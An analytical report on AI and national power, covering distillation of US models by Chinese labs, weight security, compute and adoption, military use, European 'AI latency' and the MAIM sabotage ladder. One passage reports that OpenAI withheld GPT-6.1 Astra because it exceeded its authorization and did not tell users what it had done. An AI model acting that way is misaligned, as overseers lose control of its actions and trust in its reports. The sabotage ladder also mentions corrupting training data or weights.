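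In February 2026 three American companies described organized efforts to collect their models' outputs to train other models. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had worked around its access restrictions, and Google reported similar attempts against its Gemini models. Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Anthropic said MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these and concentrated on coding and using software tools. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax switched to it within 24 hours.

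The reported volume grew in September, when Anthropic said it had disrupted campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories, including one by operators it linked to Alibaba. It attributed more than 151 million exchanges to them between May and July, according to a news report carried by the American radio station WDEZ. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) adds that one distillation case involved a model in its powerful Fable or Mythos class.

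The White House made distillation a matter of national security in an April 23 memorandum that described "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns", mainly from China (CNAS, 2026, *Adversarial Distillation*). A day earlier, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had unanimously approved a bill to identify and punish those responsible. In July, the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 on a large scale (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). On September 30, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). In October, *The Information* reported that Moonshot and DeepSeek had relied heavily on outputs from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train their latest models (The Indian Express, *DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra to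 train latest models*).

Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation. Neither Moonshot nor DeepSeek immediately answered Reuters' questions about the Astra report, which relies on anonymous sources. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* notes that nobody has independently published server logs, account records or training data proving the Astra campaigns took place, and that the dispute is mainly about breaches of service agreements. After Kratsios's accusation, several researchers also pointed to the lack of evidence, and some credited Kimi K3's technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Fortune (2026) set Anthropic's February complaint beside the $1.5 billion the company had agreed to pay authors who accused it of copying their books, a comparison that affects how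 sympathetic a victim Anthropic is but doesn't help establish whether its account is accurate.

Anthropic and OpenAI can see who sends requests to their systems, and both have published detailed figures, so large-scale data collection probably took place. They can't see what happened to the data afterwards. They also have a commercial interest in presenting a competitor's progress as borrowed.

### How much capability distillation transfers

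Nobody outside the Chinese laboratories can directly measure how much distilled data improves their models. CNAS explains that a proper experiment would involve training the same model with and without the distilled data, which would require access to a laboratory's private model and data, and hundreds of millions of dollars.

DeepSeek used the outputs of its R1 model to train several versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, a method called distillation. R1 answered 71.5 percent of questions correctly on GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science. According to Epoch AI, the 32-billion-parameter student model scored 62.1 percent and the 1.5-billion-parameter student only 33.8 percent. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, the smallest student scored 83.9 percent, compared with 97.3 percent for R1. These results suggest that distillation transfers some skills much better than others, and that a weak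 student model limits how much can be transferred.

The amount of data does not seem to be the obstacle. Epoch AI puts the data needed to distill R1 at around 4 billion tokens. CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI that the 16 million exchanges Anthropic disclosed in February contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. If the exchanges attributed to Alibaba were equally long, they would contain 1.4 to 3.8 trillion.

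Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation could let a laboratory come close to the frontier with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Imitation alone doesn't fully teach a model to reason in new situations, so a laboratory also has to build its own system for reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error.

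Analysts disagree about how much distillation contributed to the best Chinese models. CNAS argues that distillation would be "a remarkable strategic error" for such competitive firms if it were not benefiting them. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, says Kimi K3 is too strong for distillation to explain more than a small part of its ability. Both could be right, since distillation can be worthwhile even if it accounts for only a small share of a model's ability.

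The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3's uneven results fit the accusations. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so a model that learned from Claude's answers would learn little about hacking. This is plausible, but Moonshot may have put less effort into hacking than into programming. CNAS likewise says that the strengths of Chinese models in general could reflect either distillation or their developers' priorities.

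### How secure are the weights?

Stolen weights would give a state more than distillation can, including skills that the developer's filters hide from ordinary users. None of the 2026 disclosures described above alleges such a theft. CNAS says American companies have invested heavily in cybersecurity and programs against disloyal insiders, and sees distillation as a way around these defenses.

The 2024 RAND study *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Sella Nevo and colleagues, set out five levels of security, the highest meant to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states. It concluded that defending weights against such states would need much more investment over the coming years. Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, but did not claim in its policy at the time that it could stop state programs that targeted the company specifically. These documents are too old to show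 how well laboratories protect their weights now. A successful theft might also never become public, so the lack of a known case is only weak evidence that the defenses work.

### What spying did for the Soviet bomb

The Soviet atomic program shows how much a state can gain from stolen knowledge when it still has to build the industry to use it. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American weapons laboratory in Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945. The first Soviet bomb, tested on August 29, 1949, closely followed that design. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway estimates that espionage saved the Soviet Union one to two years. The crash program took four years from August 1945, so on this estimate it would have taken five or six without espionage.

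Fuchs could not supply uranium, reactors or plants to separate plutonium. The Soviet Union had little uranium at first, and its chief bomb designer, Yuli Khariton, recalled that the uranium Soviet teams found in Germany had saved about a year, so the raw material may have saved as much time as the spying. The first Soviet production reactor did not start until 1948. Los Alamos accounted for only about 4 percent of spending on the American project, while the sites that made fissile material accounted for more than 80 percent.

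Soviet scientists also repeated many of the American calculations and experiments, partly because Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the program, suspected that the intelligence might be false. That work helped them design their own bomb, which was lighter and considerably more powerful than the copy. They tested it in 1951.

The comparison supports the claim that copying does not replace an industry, but stolen weights are a finished product, whereas Fuchs handed over bomb-making instructions without the material. A state with enough chips could use the weights almost at once, so the theft might save far more of the work than Fuchs's did. But weights don't include the instructions for making them, and the state would learn less about making the next model than Soviet scientists learned from having to build everything themselves.

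### National programs built on open weights

Several governments have chosen to adapt open models rather than compete at the frontier. AI Singapore, a national research program, develops SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages. It trained its first small models from scratch in 2023 but built later versions on weights published by Meta, Google and, from late 2025, Alibaba. It trains these models further on regional text, which improves their performance in languages such as Indonesian, Thai and Tamil at a small fraction of the cost of training a new model.

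SEA-LION's changes of supplier show that a state need not depend on any one publisher. Engineers can repeat the additional training on a new base model, but must retest the result. Japanese researchers have adapted Meta's Llama in the same way for their Swallow models, and the United Arab Emirates built its K2 Think reasoning model on Alibaba's Qwen.

Switzerland's public universities and national supercomputing center instead trained their own model, Apertus, from scratch and published it in 2025. Apertus is well short of the frontier, but the Swiss have the data, the code and a team that has completed a large training run. A state that only adapts foreign models has none of these.

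Running open-weight models also has advantages over renting a foreign model online. AISI points out that users can run them without sending data to the provider, and that the provider can't change or withdraw them. A government that relies on them for public services is safe from a sudden cutoff, as long as it has its own chips or a host it trusts.

### Could publishers close their models?

Publishers can't recall weights that others have downloaded, but they can keep the next version private, and some have begun to do so. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued for open models in 2024, yet Epoch AI lists the company's Muse Spark, released in April 2026, as available only through Meta's own service. By then Meta was planning to offer open versions eventually. Among Chinese companies, Alibaba has also moved toward closed releases, while Baidu moved toward open ones after DeepSeek's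 success with R1.

Business reasons could lead publishers to keep releasing open weights or to stop. Open weights help Chinese companies win users abroad, and Cloutier, Kan and colleagues argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agentic tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue. But the better the models become, the more a company gives up by letting others run them for free. Governments might also intervene. The American and Chinese governments both have reason to worry about models that can help attack computer networks, and AISI calls the risk of misuse from such releases "persistent and irreversible".

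If every leading publisher closed its next model, dependent states could keep running their public services, but they would fall another month behind every month. In the example above, a year after the releases stopped, a state that had been four months behind would face rivals whose models could handle tasks 16 times as long as its own could. It could pay for access to a closed model, which the provider or the provider's government could cut off, or try to train its own.

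American defenses against distillation might also slow the supply of open models, even if no publisher stops releasing them. Anthropic says new measures have cut the data that distillers harvest from it by about 90 to 99 percent, though sources in the October reports said Chinese laboratories responded by turning to OpenAI. If Chinese developers depend on such data and every American laboratory restricted it, China's open models would improve more slowly, and so would the national models that Singapore and others build on them. A country worried about this could keep a small training team, as Switzerland has done, so it could continue from the last open release instead of starting from nothing.

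## When does a trained model become power a state can use?

A state that has trained or copied a model may still get no benefit from it. The developer has to decide who may use the model, somebody has to supply the chips to run it, and an army unit or a company has to change how it works. Each step takes time and can leave some of the model's capabilities unused.

| Stage | Who can use the model | What the state has |
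|---|---|---|
| Inside the company | The developer's own staff | Latent power, unless officials have arranged access |
| Release to selected users | Customers the developer has vetted | Fielded power, but only for agencies with access |
| General release | Anyone who pays, within the developer's filters | A tool that rivals may also be able to buy |
| Built into work | Units, agencies and firms that rely on it for real tasks | Fielded power |

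Models don't always go through these stages in order, since an intelligence agency could use one that the public never sees. A model can also be at two stages at once, because a developer may sell some of its functions and hold back others.

### GPT-6 Astra and its successors

On September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its GPT-6 Astra model had reached the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. At that level, a model with the right tools can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had already delayed parts of Astra's development and release to strengthen safeguards.

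Two days later the company released the model to a limited set of organizations and promised access to paying users and software developers over the following days, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Customers could use it for defensive tasks such as checking code for flaws, but Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that OpenAI blocked requests for exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw.

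OpenAI offered a version built for hacking about nine weeks later. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* dates the release of GPT-6 Cyber to November 5 and says only selected security customers got it at first. OpenAI's researchers had already used the model to find 81 serious flaws in the Firefox browser and to develop exploits for 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system. The Linux search cost $1.2 million, according to TechCrunch reporting relayed by The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026). That is about $1,270 per flaw. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* says outsiders have verified little of this, though Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated the browser flaws as severe.

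So an unreleased model can already be fielded power for the company that made it. OpenAI reported the flaws so that others could fix them. A government with the same model could have kept the flaws secret and exploited them.

OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, altogether. In late September the company said the model was not good enough at staying within its authorization or at telling users what it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI also briefly paused training of its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting off their internet access. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, nearly two months after it withheld GPT-6.1.

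In October, GPT-6.1 was trained but not released, so only a count of trained models would have included it. The count of released models was probably the better guide to fielded power in this case, because an army would also have trouble using a model that exceeds its orders. But OpenAI could have released GPT-6.1 quickly if it had accepted the risk, so a rival could not safely ignore it.

Reports differ on how much of the restricted hacking ability is now on general sale. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* claims that GPT-6.2 gives any buyer abilities comparable to those OpenAI had limited to vetted teams two weeks earlier. *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Major AI Performance Upgrades*, from the cryptocurrency news site CoinGape, reports that OpenAI still restricts some high-risk requests. Both could be right if the model has the ability but filters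 keep most customers from using all of it. The conversion time for the blocked part would then be the time OpenAI needs to change a setting or approve a customer.

Anthropic and Google also reserve their strongest hacking tools for vetted users, as Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* points out, so other buyers get weaker tools than these companies have. TechCrunch reported that some security researchers feel these limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed.

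### When a company's model counts as its government's power

The American government mostly gets AI models as a customer of the companies that make them. OpenAI is backing a $1 billion program to subsidize access to its security tools for government agencies and essential services that lack resources, but OpenAI decides whom to admit and what the model will refuse to do. If a company declined to supply a model, the government could invoke the Defense Production Act, but the act might not cover a product the company has never offered, such as GPT-6.1.

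Chinese companies have less legal room to refuse. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. Many leading Chinese models also have open weights, which gives China's army easy access but no exclusive advantage.

A private model should count as a government's fielded power if its agencies use it now and could keep using it in a crisis. If the government would first have to negotiate with the company or go to court, the model is still latent power. By this standard, the United States has less fielded power than its companies' products suggest, and China may face fewer legal delays in turning its models into fielded power. But American companies might cooperate quickly in an emergency, which would remove much of the difference.

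### How many copies can work at once

A state that has a model and permission to use it still needs compute for inference. The number of copies that can work at the same time is roughly

N = G × u × s / r

- N is the number of copies working at once.
- G is the number of chips available for inference, in H100-equivalents.
- u is the share of their capacity that the chips actually use.
- s is the number of tokens per second that one fully used chip can produce, added up over all the copies it serves.
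- r is the number of tokens per second that each working copy produces.

Suppose a government has 100,000 H100-equivalents for inference, somewhat more than Huawei's Horinger data center now holds. If the chips run at half capacity, each chip can produce 200 tokens per second, and each copy of the model needs 50, the government could run 100,000 × 0.5 × 200 / 50 = 200,000 copies. These three assumptions are illustrative, not measurements. If a larger model cut output per chip to 50 tokens per second, the government could run only 50,000 copies. The totals depend heavily on the assumptions, but a rival with ten times as many similar chips could run ten times as many copies of the same model.

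Renting enough capacity to run all 200,000 copies around the clock would cost about $12.6 billion a year at list price for output tokens alone. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) gives a list price of $40 per million output tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra. A copy that produces 50 tokens per second writes 180,000 in an hour, which costs $7.20. Input tokens cost another $8 per million, and AI agents often read far more than they write. A government could probably negotiate a discount, but the provider's supply of chips would still limit how many copies the government could run.

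Better models can partly make up for scarce chips. OpenAI claims that GPT-6.2 Astra did better than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost. CoinGape reports that the price per token fell by only 20 percent, so most of the saving must come from using fewer tokens. If the newer model saves as many tokens on a ministry's work, the same chips could do more than twice as much of it. A state that stays with an older copied model would miss both this gain and the newer model's better answers.

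Pruet and colleagues suggest two measures for comparing states at this layer. "National Inference Compute" would be the rate at which a country can keep producing model output of a given quality. "Compute Mobilization Latency" would be the time between a government's decision to use computing power for a national purpose and that capacity coming online. This is a conversion time with a clear end point. A country could score well on the first measure but badly on the second if its chips were scattered among companies its armed forces had never worked with. Both measures would be more useful than a count of chips, but neither covers whether people can use the output.

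### Ding on the spread of technology

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that spreading a technology through an economy matters more for national power than inventing it. He studies general-purpose technologies such as electricity and computers, which many industries can use. He thinks the larger gains come after the early profits from new industries, and go to the country whose ordinary firms adopt the technology most widely. The usual view is that a state rises by dominating those new industries and collecting the profits before others catch up.

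One of Ding's cases compares Germany and the United States in the late nineteenth century. Germany led in chemistry, the most celebrated science-based industry of the time. The United States was better at spreading machine tools and standardized parts across many industries, and it became the leading economy. Ding attributes this largely to institutions that trained many ordinary engineers and linked them to firms, even where American science was weaker. He makes a similar argument about the late twentieth century, when Japan excelled in electronics but the United States adopted computers more widely.

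If Ding is right, a lead of several months in frontier models should matter less than the number of firms that know how to use a good model. He also argues that China is weaker at spreading new technologies than at inventing them, so counting its research papers or patents would overstate its power.

The main difficulty in applying Ding's theory to AI is timing. The technologies he studied took decades to spread, and a crisis could come within a few years. A government may also need only one competent unit, rather than thousands of productive firms, to use a model like GPT-6 Cyber. And if AI speeds up AI research, the leading developer could extend its lead before any country benefits from wide adoption. These objections are strongest for cyberattacks and other uses that a small group can carry out, and weaker for national wealth, which depends on what millions of people produce.

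### Conversion loss in firms

Surveys suggest that adoption is still limited even in the country with the strongest models. When the US Census Bureau asked a large sample of firms in July 2026 whether they used AI, 22 percent said yes, up from 18 percent on the same question eight months earlier. At that pace, half of American firms would be using AI in early 2031, though adoption could speed up, as it has with many earlier technologies.

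The survey measures how many firms use AI but not how much they use it. A shop whose owner sometimes asks a chatbot for help counts the same as a bank that has rebuilt a department around AI agents. The survey also counts each firm once, whatever its size, and most firms are small, so the share of workers or output affected could be quite different from 22 percent.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang compared the effects of adopting AI at several stages of software production, from writing code to releasing finished versions to downloads. According to MIT Sloan's September 2026 summary of their work, AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 percent but releases by only 30 percent, with no corresponding rise in downloads.

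If releases had grown in proportion to coding activity, they would also have risen by 180 percent. They rose by only a sixth of that, which would mean a conversion loss of about 83 percent between writing code and releasing it. This estimate is high because 180 percent is the largest effect on activity, and a release may now contain more improvements than before. Programmers may also have written more code for the same result. Still, people have to decide what to build, check it and persuade others to use it, and faster coding does little to speed up these steps.

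These results support Ding's view that invention alone brings limited gains. Pruet and colleagues draw a comparison with early electric factories, where owners replaced a central steam engine with an electric motor. The larger gains came once firms rearranged their factories, and firms using AI today may be at a similar early point. If so, the loss measured in 2026 would be a poor guide to the loss in 2036.

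### Horowitz on military innovations

Adoption capacity theory, which the political scientist Michael Horowitz set out in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), predicts who will benefit from a military innovation based on the money and organizational change it requires. The money required depends on the cost of each unit and on whether civilian industry already makes the technology. Organizational change is harder for armed forces that define their mission narrowly, experiment little or have gone a long time without a major upheaval.

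The two requirements can favor different states. Nuclear weapons were very expensive but did not force armies to reorganize completely, so rich states could adopt them. Aircraft carriers required both money and organizational change. Britain built the first ones, but its navy long treated aircraft mainly as support for its battleships, while the American and Japanese navies went further in building their fleets around carriers. Horowitz expects the balance of power to shift more when an innovation requires a great deal of organizational change, because established powers find such innovations harder to copy.

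In a 2018 article on AI, Horowitz expected systems based on commercial technology to spread faster than systems useful only for war. That would shorten any lead in basic models, and differences in organization between armed forces would last longer. Former Navy Secretary Richard Danzig made the same point to Pruet and colleagues when he compared a military that has AI but can't assimilate it to a guest at a feast whose jaw is wired shut.

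A serious objection to Horowitz's theory is that analysts can reliably judge an organization's readiness only after it has succeeded or failed. His indicators, such as research spending and an organization's age, are rough, and a frightened government may force through changes that its armed forces resisted in peacetime. The theory also works best once a war has shown what the innovation looks like in practice. Nobody yet knows whether AI's equivalent of the carrier fleet will be a swarm of drones, a faster planning staff or something else, so it is hard to say which army is organized for it.

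### The American and Chinese armed forces

The best public evidence on military adoption concerns GenAI.mil, a website that gives the US Defense Department's staff access to commercial AI models. It opened with Google's Gemini in December 2025, when about 80,000 people in the department used generative AI. By September 2026, 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used the site, according to *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026). A senior official estimated that about 500,000 of them used AI nearly every day.

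The larger numbers are easy to misread. *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) reported 1.5 million daily users in June, three times the September estimate of half a million near-daily users. DefenseScoop (2026) had reported in June only that 1.5 million personnel were using the platform, not that they used it daily. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) gives a weekly figure higher than the department's other count of everyone who had ever used the site. These two counts may date from different weeks or define a user differently, so the estimate of half a million regular users is the most informative.

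Average use also seems to have been light in the first months. CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) reported 1.3 million users and more than 57 million prompts by late May. That is about 44 prompts per user in less than six months, or roughly two a week. Many people joined late, so the typical rate among active users must have been higher.

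The War Department took at least eight months to get ChatGPT from a contract to its staff, though civilians could use the product immediately. It signed an agreement with OpenAI in 2025 but did not add ChatGPT to GenAI.mil until August 31, 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil*. The military version handles unclassified information and is meant for planning, policy, logistics and administration. In September, officials still described putting frontier models on the secret and top-secret networks as a plan.

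The Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, claims that staff have deployed hundreds of thousands of AI agents and cut many tasks from months to days. Some of those agents may do valuable work, but the number created does not show how many staff still use. Fast adoption of a chat website is also compatible with Horowitz's theory, because using one requires little organizational change. A better test would be whether commands can now plan an operation with fewer staff or in less time.

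The Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources and helps commanders choose targets, is closer to combat than GenAI.mil. Harper also reported in September that more than 100,000 personnel use it. Its use is much stronger evidence of fielded military power than the use of GenAI.mil, although the number of users doesn't measure results in either case.

The department's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said in September that neither the department nor industry has enough computing capacity to put AI into everything. He wants staff to use models no larger than a task needs, which would reduce the cost of inference.

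Evidence about the Chinese armed forces is older and consists mostly of contracts, patents and exhibits. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (CSET, 2025) analyzed nearly 3,000 AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024 and found that many suppliers were not traditional state-owned arms makers. Reuters reported in October 2025 that military tenders mentioned DeepSeek's models and that the state-owned arms company Norinco had shown a vehicle that used one. Awards show that the army is buying from civilian AI firms, and tenders show what it wants to buy, but neither shows how many soldiers have a working system. A vehicle at an exhibition may be only a prototype.

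The American armed forces therefore lead in documented use of AI, mostly in office work. The size of their real lead is unclear, because China's military has less reason to publicize its successes and does not have to reassure voters that their money is well spent. It could have useful systems that outsiders have not seen, or have bought many systems that its units rarely use.

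## Does the comparison between nuclear latency and AI hold?

The more a state builds foreign AI models into its ministries, firms and armed forces, the more it loses if the supplier cuts off access. Europe has this problem because the strongest models are American and it would struggle to match them. *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe's AI Strategy* (Ward-Jackson and McBride, 2026) proposes a solution from nuclear strategy, which it calls "AI latency". Europe would keep the ability to build a "good enough" frontier model quickly in a crisis, without developing one beforehand. The paper names Japan as the clearest example of a country that has kept such an option with nuclear weapons.

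An independent European digital industry would cost about $300 billion and take ten years, according to an estimate they cite, and they consider that unaffordable. The economist Luis Garicano and others want Europe to concentrate on using AI made elsewhere, which would leave it without a fallback. Ward-Jackson and McBride don't expect all of Europe to agree on a plan, so they suggest a coalition of willing countries. Each would need a national body with real expertise in open models, such as the company Mistral in France or the AI Security Institute in Britain. The coalition would then need five things:

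- a permanent laboratory that distills and adapts leading open-weight models, as Singapore does with SEA-LION
- shared datasets, and enough compute on European soil for serious training
- engineers who know every stage of making a model, from preparing data to deployment
- governments that buy some open-source AI and practice switching between suppliers
- an agreement on which events would activate the reserve

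Ward-Jackson and McBride warn that Europe could be paralyzed in a crisis without an agreed trigger. They suggest sudden export restrictions, lost access to online models in critical sectors, or diverging regulations as possible triggers, and want an AI equivalent of Article 5, NATO's mutual defense clause. A sudden cutoff would work as a trigger because everyone would notice it, but regulations can diverge over years, so members could argue about whether a crisis had begun. Article 5 lets each ally decide how to respond, so an AI version might commit governments to less than its name suggests.

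### Could Europe activate it in time?

Ward-Jackson and McBride set no deadline and give no amount of compute, and their proposal doesn't seem to have drawn a published reply. Its practicality therefore has to be judged from other evidence on chips, data centers and open models, and depends largely on what activation would involve.

| Task after the trigger | What Europe must already have | Likely time |
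|---|---|---|
| Move public services to a downloaded open-weight model | Chips, tested software, trained staff | Days to weeks |
| Train a new good-enough model | A working cluster, data, an experienced team | Months |
| Build a data center for the work | Chips on order, a site, electricity | One to two years, or more for the largest |

Only the last estimate rests on a record of actual projects. The others are rough inferences, but the order is unlikely to change. Europe could activate a reserve in time if it had already installed the chips and rehearsed the switch. That reserve would be close to fielded power, since Europe would only have to decide to use it. If Europe still had to build the data centers, the crisis might be over before they opened.

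Training one good-enough model is probably not the hardest part, since in normal times a customer can rent enough compute to train a model like DeepSeek's V3. But the most likely crisis is a dispute with Washington, and American cloud companies might then refuse to rent to Europeans. American-owned chips in Europe are therefore a less reliable source of compute than chips that Europeans own. A European government could seize an American company's data center, but it would then lose its supply of new chips and perhaps software updates.

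Running the model widely would take more compute than training it. On the earlier illustrative inference figures, 100,000 H100-equivalents could run 200,000 copies at once. That might keep the essential work of several governments going, but it would not replace a continent's AI services. The model would also be some months behind the ones it replaced, and further behind in hacking than in office work. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so a reserve meant to protect Europe from an American cutoff would depend on Chinese companies continuing to release their weights.

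Ward-Jackson and McBride say AI latency would also deter, but in a different way from nuclear latency. A state with nuclear latency threatens to punish an aggressor. A European AI reserve would be more like an emergency stock of oil than like Japan's plutonium, because it would make a cutoff less damaging and so give a supplier less reason to threaten one. Strategists call this deterrence by denial.

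### Comparing the features

| Feature | Nuclear weapons | AI | Effect on the value of latent AI capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | A first bomb is fairly clear | Capability rises by degrees | Higher for practical use, lower for threats |
| Pace | An old design still destroys a city | The frontier keeps moving | Lower |
| Storage | Plutonium lasts for decades | Chips fall behind within years | Lower |
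| Peacetime use | The fissile material rarely pays for itself | Chips and engineers earn money | Higher, but less capacity is spare |
| Copying | Each bomb needs its own fissile material | One model can run on many chips | Higher for states with many chips |

A state can benefit from AI capacity long before it finishes converting it, because a data center at half its planned size can run about half as many copies of a model, whereas half a bomb is useless. Threats to build AI power are also harder to make, because rivals can't see when the state has carried one out. No event marks the change as clearly as a nuclear test does, and nobody could name the day on which Europe became an AI power. Restraint is harder to show because engineers train dangerous and harmless models on the same kinds of chips, while a government can show nuclear restraint by avoiding work that only a bomb requires.

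*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes AI as a moving target, unlike nuclear weapons. A bomb built to a 1945 design would still be devastating today, whereas an AI model soon falls behind newer ones. A European reserve would therefore need regular updating, and its planners would have to reconsider each year what counted as "good enough".

Chips lose value in two ways. Nvidia's expected output for 2026 works out at almost four H100-equivalents per chip, so one new chip does the rated work of nearly four from 2022. The state's share of world compute also falls when others keep buying:

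S(t) = S(0) / gᵗ

- S(t) is the state's share of the world's compute after t years in which it buys nothing.
- S(0) is its share at the start.
- g is the factor by which the world's compute grows each year.

Epoch AI estimated that the world's AI compute grew 2.6 times in one recent year. At that rate, a state that held 5 percent of it and bought no more chips would have 1.9 percent after a year and 0.7 percent after two. Plutonium is much more durable. Its main isotope has a half-life of about 24,000 years, although another isotope in plutonium from power reactors decays within decades and makes the material harder to handle. Japan can leave its stock almost unchanged and keep most of its option to build nuclear weapons, while a state with AI latency has to keep buying chips. Buildings, grid connections and skilled staff last longer than chips but can't replace them.

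Companies will pay to use AI capacity in peacetime, which gives it a large advantage over Japan's costly reprocessing plant. Ward-Jackson and McBride plausibly argue that AI engineers would strengthen ordinary businesses between crises. Chips are a harder case, because a state must either take them from paying customers in a crisis or leave them idle until then. Commercial use still makes latent AI capacity less provocative than an enrichment plant, since nearly every rich country wants data centers for ordinary reasons.

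A state could convert latent AI power into fielded power very suddenly, because it can copy a finished model onto every suitable chip it controls, whereas a second bomb requires several more kilograms of plutonium. Easy copying favors the United States and China, which have the most chips. It also makes the ability to train models less valuable, because a state that can download a good model gets much of the benefit without training one.

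Taken together, the differences make latent AI capacity more useful as insurance but weaker as a threat.

### Can latent AI capacity deter an attack?

Fuhrmann's three mechanisms of latent deterrence concern nuclear weapons, so applying them to AI is largely inference. Deterrence by proliferation applies poorly to AI. A state could threaten to build its own frontier models if others pressured it, but its rivals would expect it to build them anyway if it could, because they are valuable in peacetime. In the earlier inequality, p₀ would be almost as high as p₁, so the threat would add little. Carrying it out would also do rivals little harm in a world that already has several frontier developers. Threatening to publish the weights of a dangerous model would be harsher, since nobody could recall them, but publication would endanger the state's own people and its friends as much as its enemies.

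AI offers a partial counterpart to deterrence by delayed attack, though this is also an inference. A government under attack could take over chips within weeks and use them to find flaws in the enemy's networks or to plan operations, which could be much quicker than building a bomb. But the attacker would have less to fear, because hacking has never done damage on the scale of a nuclear strike. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that high-impact cyberattacks have been rare even in wars involving states with strong cyber capabilities. Better models could change that, but the attacker would also have time to destroy the data centers.

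Deterrence by doubt, which depends on uncertainty about what a state has, has the closest counterpart in AI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) observe in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its capabilities are imprecise. One can infer that a cautious rival might hold back for fear of a strong unreleased model, but doubt deters only when the rival overestimates what the state has. Rendall and colleagues expect the uncertainty to make war more likely, because two governments could read the same evidence differently and both expect to win.

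### Would rivals sabotage a bid for dominance?

A state's nuclear program can give a rival a reason to attack if the rival thinks the state is racing for a bomb. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that racing for superintelligence, which they define as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, would also give rivals a reason to attack.

Hendrycks and colleagues start from two outcomes that rivals would find unacceptable. If the leading state controlled a superintelligence, it might locate every enemy submarine and missile launcher or build an impenetrable missile defense. That would cancel its rivals' nuclear deterrents and give it a "strategic monopoly." If the state lost control of the system, everyone would be in danger. Rivals would therefore try to disable the project before it succeeded, and each government, expecting this, would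 hold back. The researchers call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They think it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

They arrange the possible attacks on a ladder:

1. Spies learn about the project from employees' devices and messages.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly corrupt training data or weights, so that the finished model disappoints.
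3. Hackers openly disrupt a data center's cooling or a nearby power plant.
4. Armed forces strike data centers or their power supply.
5. The conflict widens to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think military strikes on data centers are probably unnecessary, because hacking is cheaper and harder to trace. Training runs often go wrong on their own, so engineers may not recognize sabotage. They also say that data centers above ground can't currently be defended against hypersonic missiles. Building one underground would take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and rivals could sabotage it during construction.

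"Superintelligence Strategy", which argues that states would sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance, criticizes a 2024 proposal by a US congressional commission for a Manhattan Project to build advanced AI. It argues that satellites would easily spot such a site, and it doubts that China would wait for the project to succeed. To keep the standoff stable, the paper recommends that governments explain in advance which actions would provoke which responses, build large data centers far from cities, and let inspectors distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary services.

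*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also treats a regime based on threats of sabotage as a possible default, and it gives three nuclear precedents: Allied sabotage of the German program in the Second World War, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's program, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. These cases show that states sabotage dangerous programs, but they are weaker evidence that sabotage works. North Korea built nuclear weapons anyway, and Iran later enriched uranium on a large scale. Germany never got a bomb, but sabotage was only one of its difficulties.

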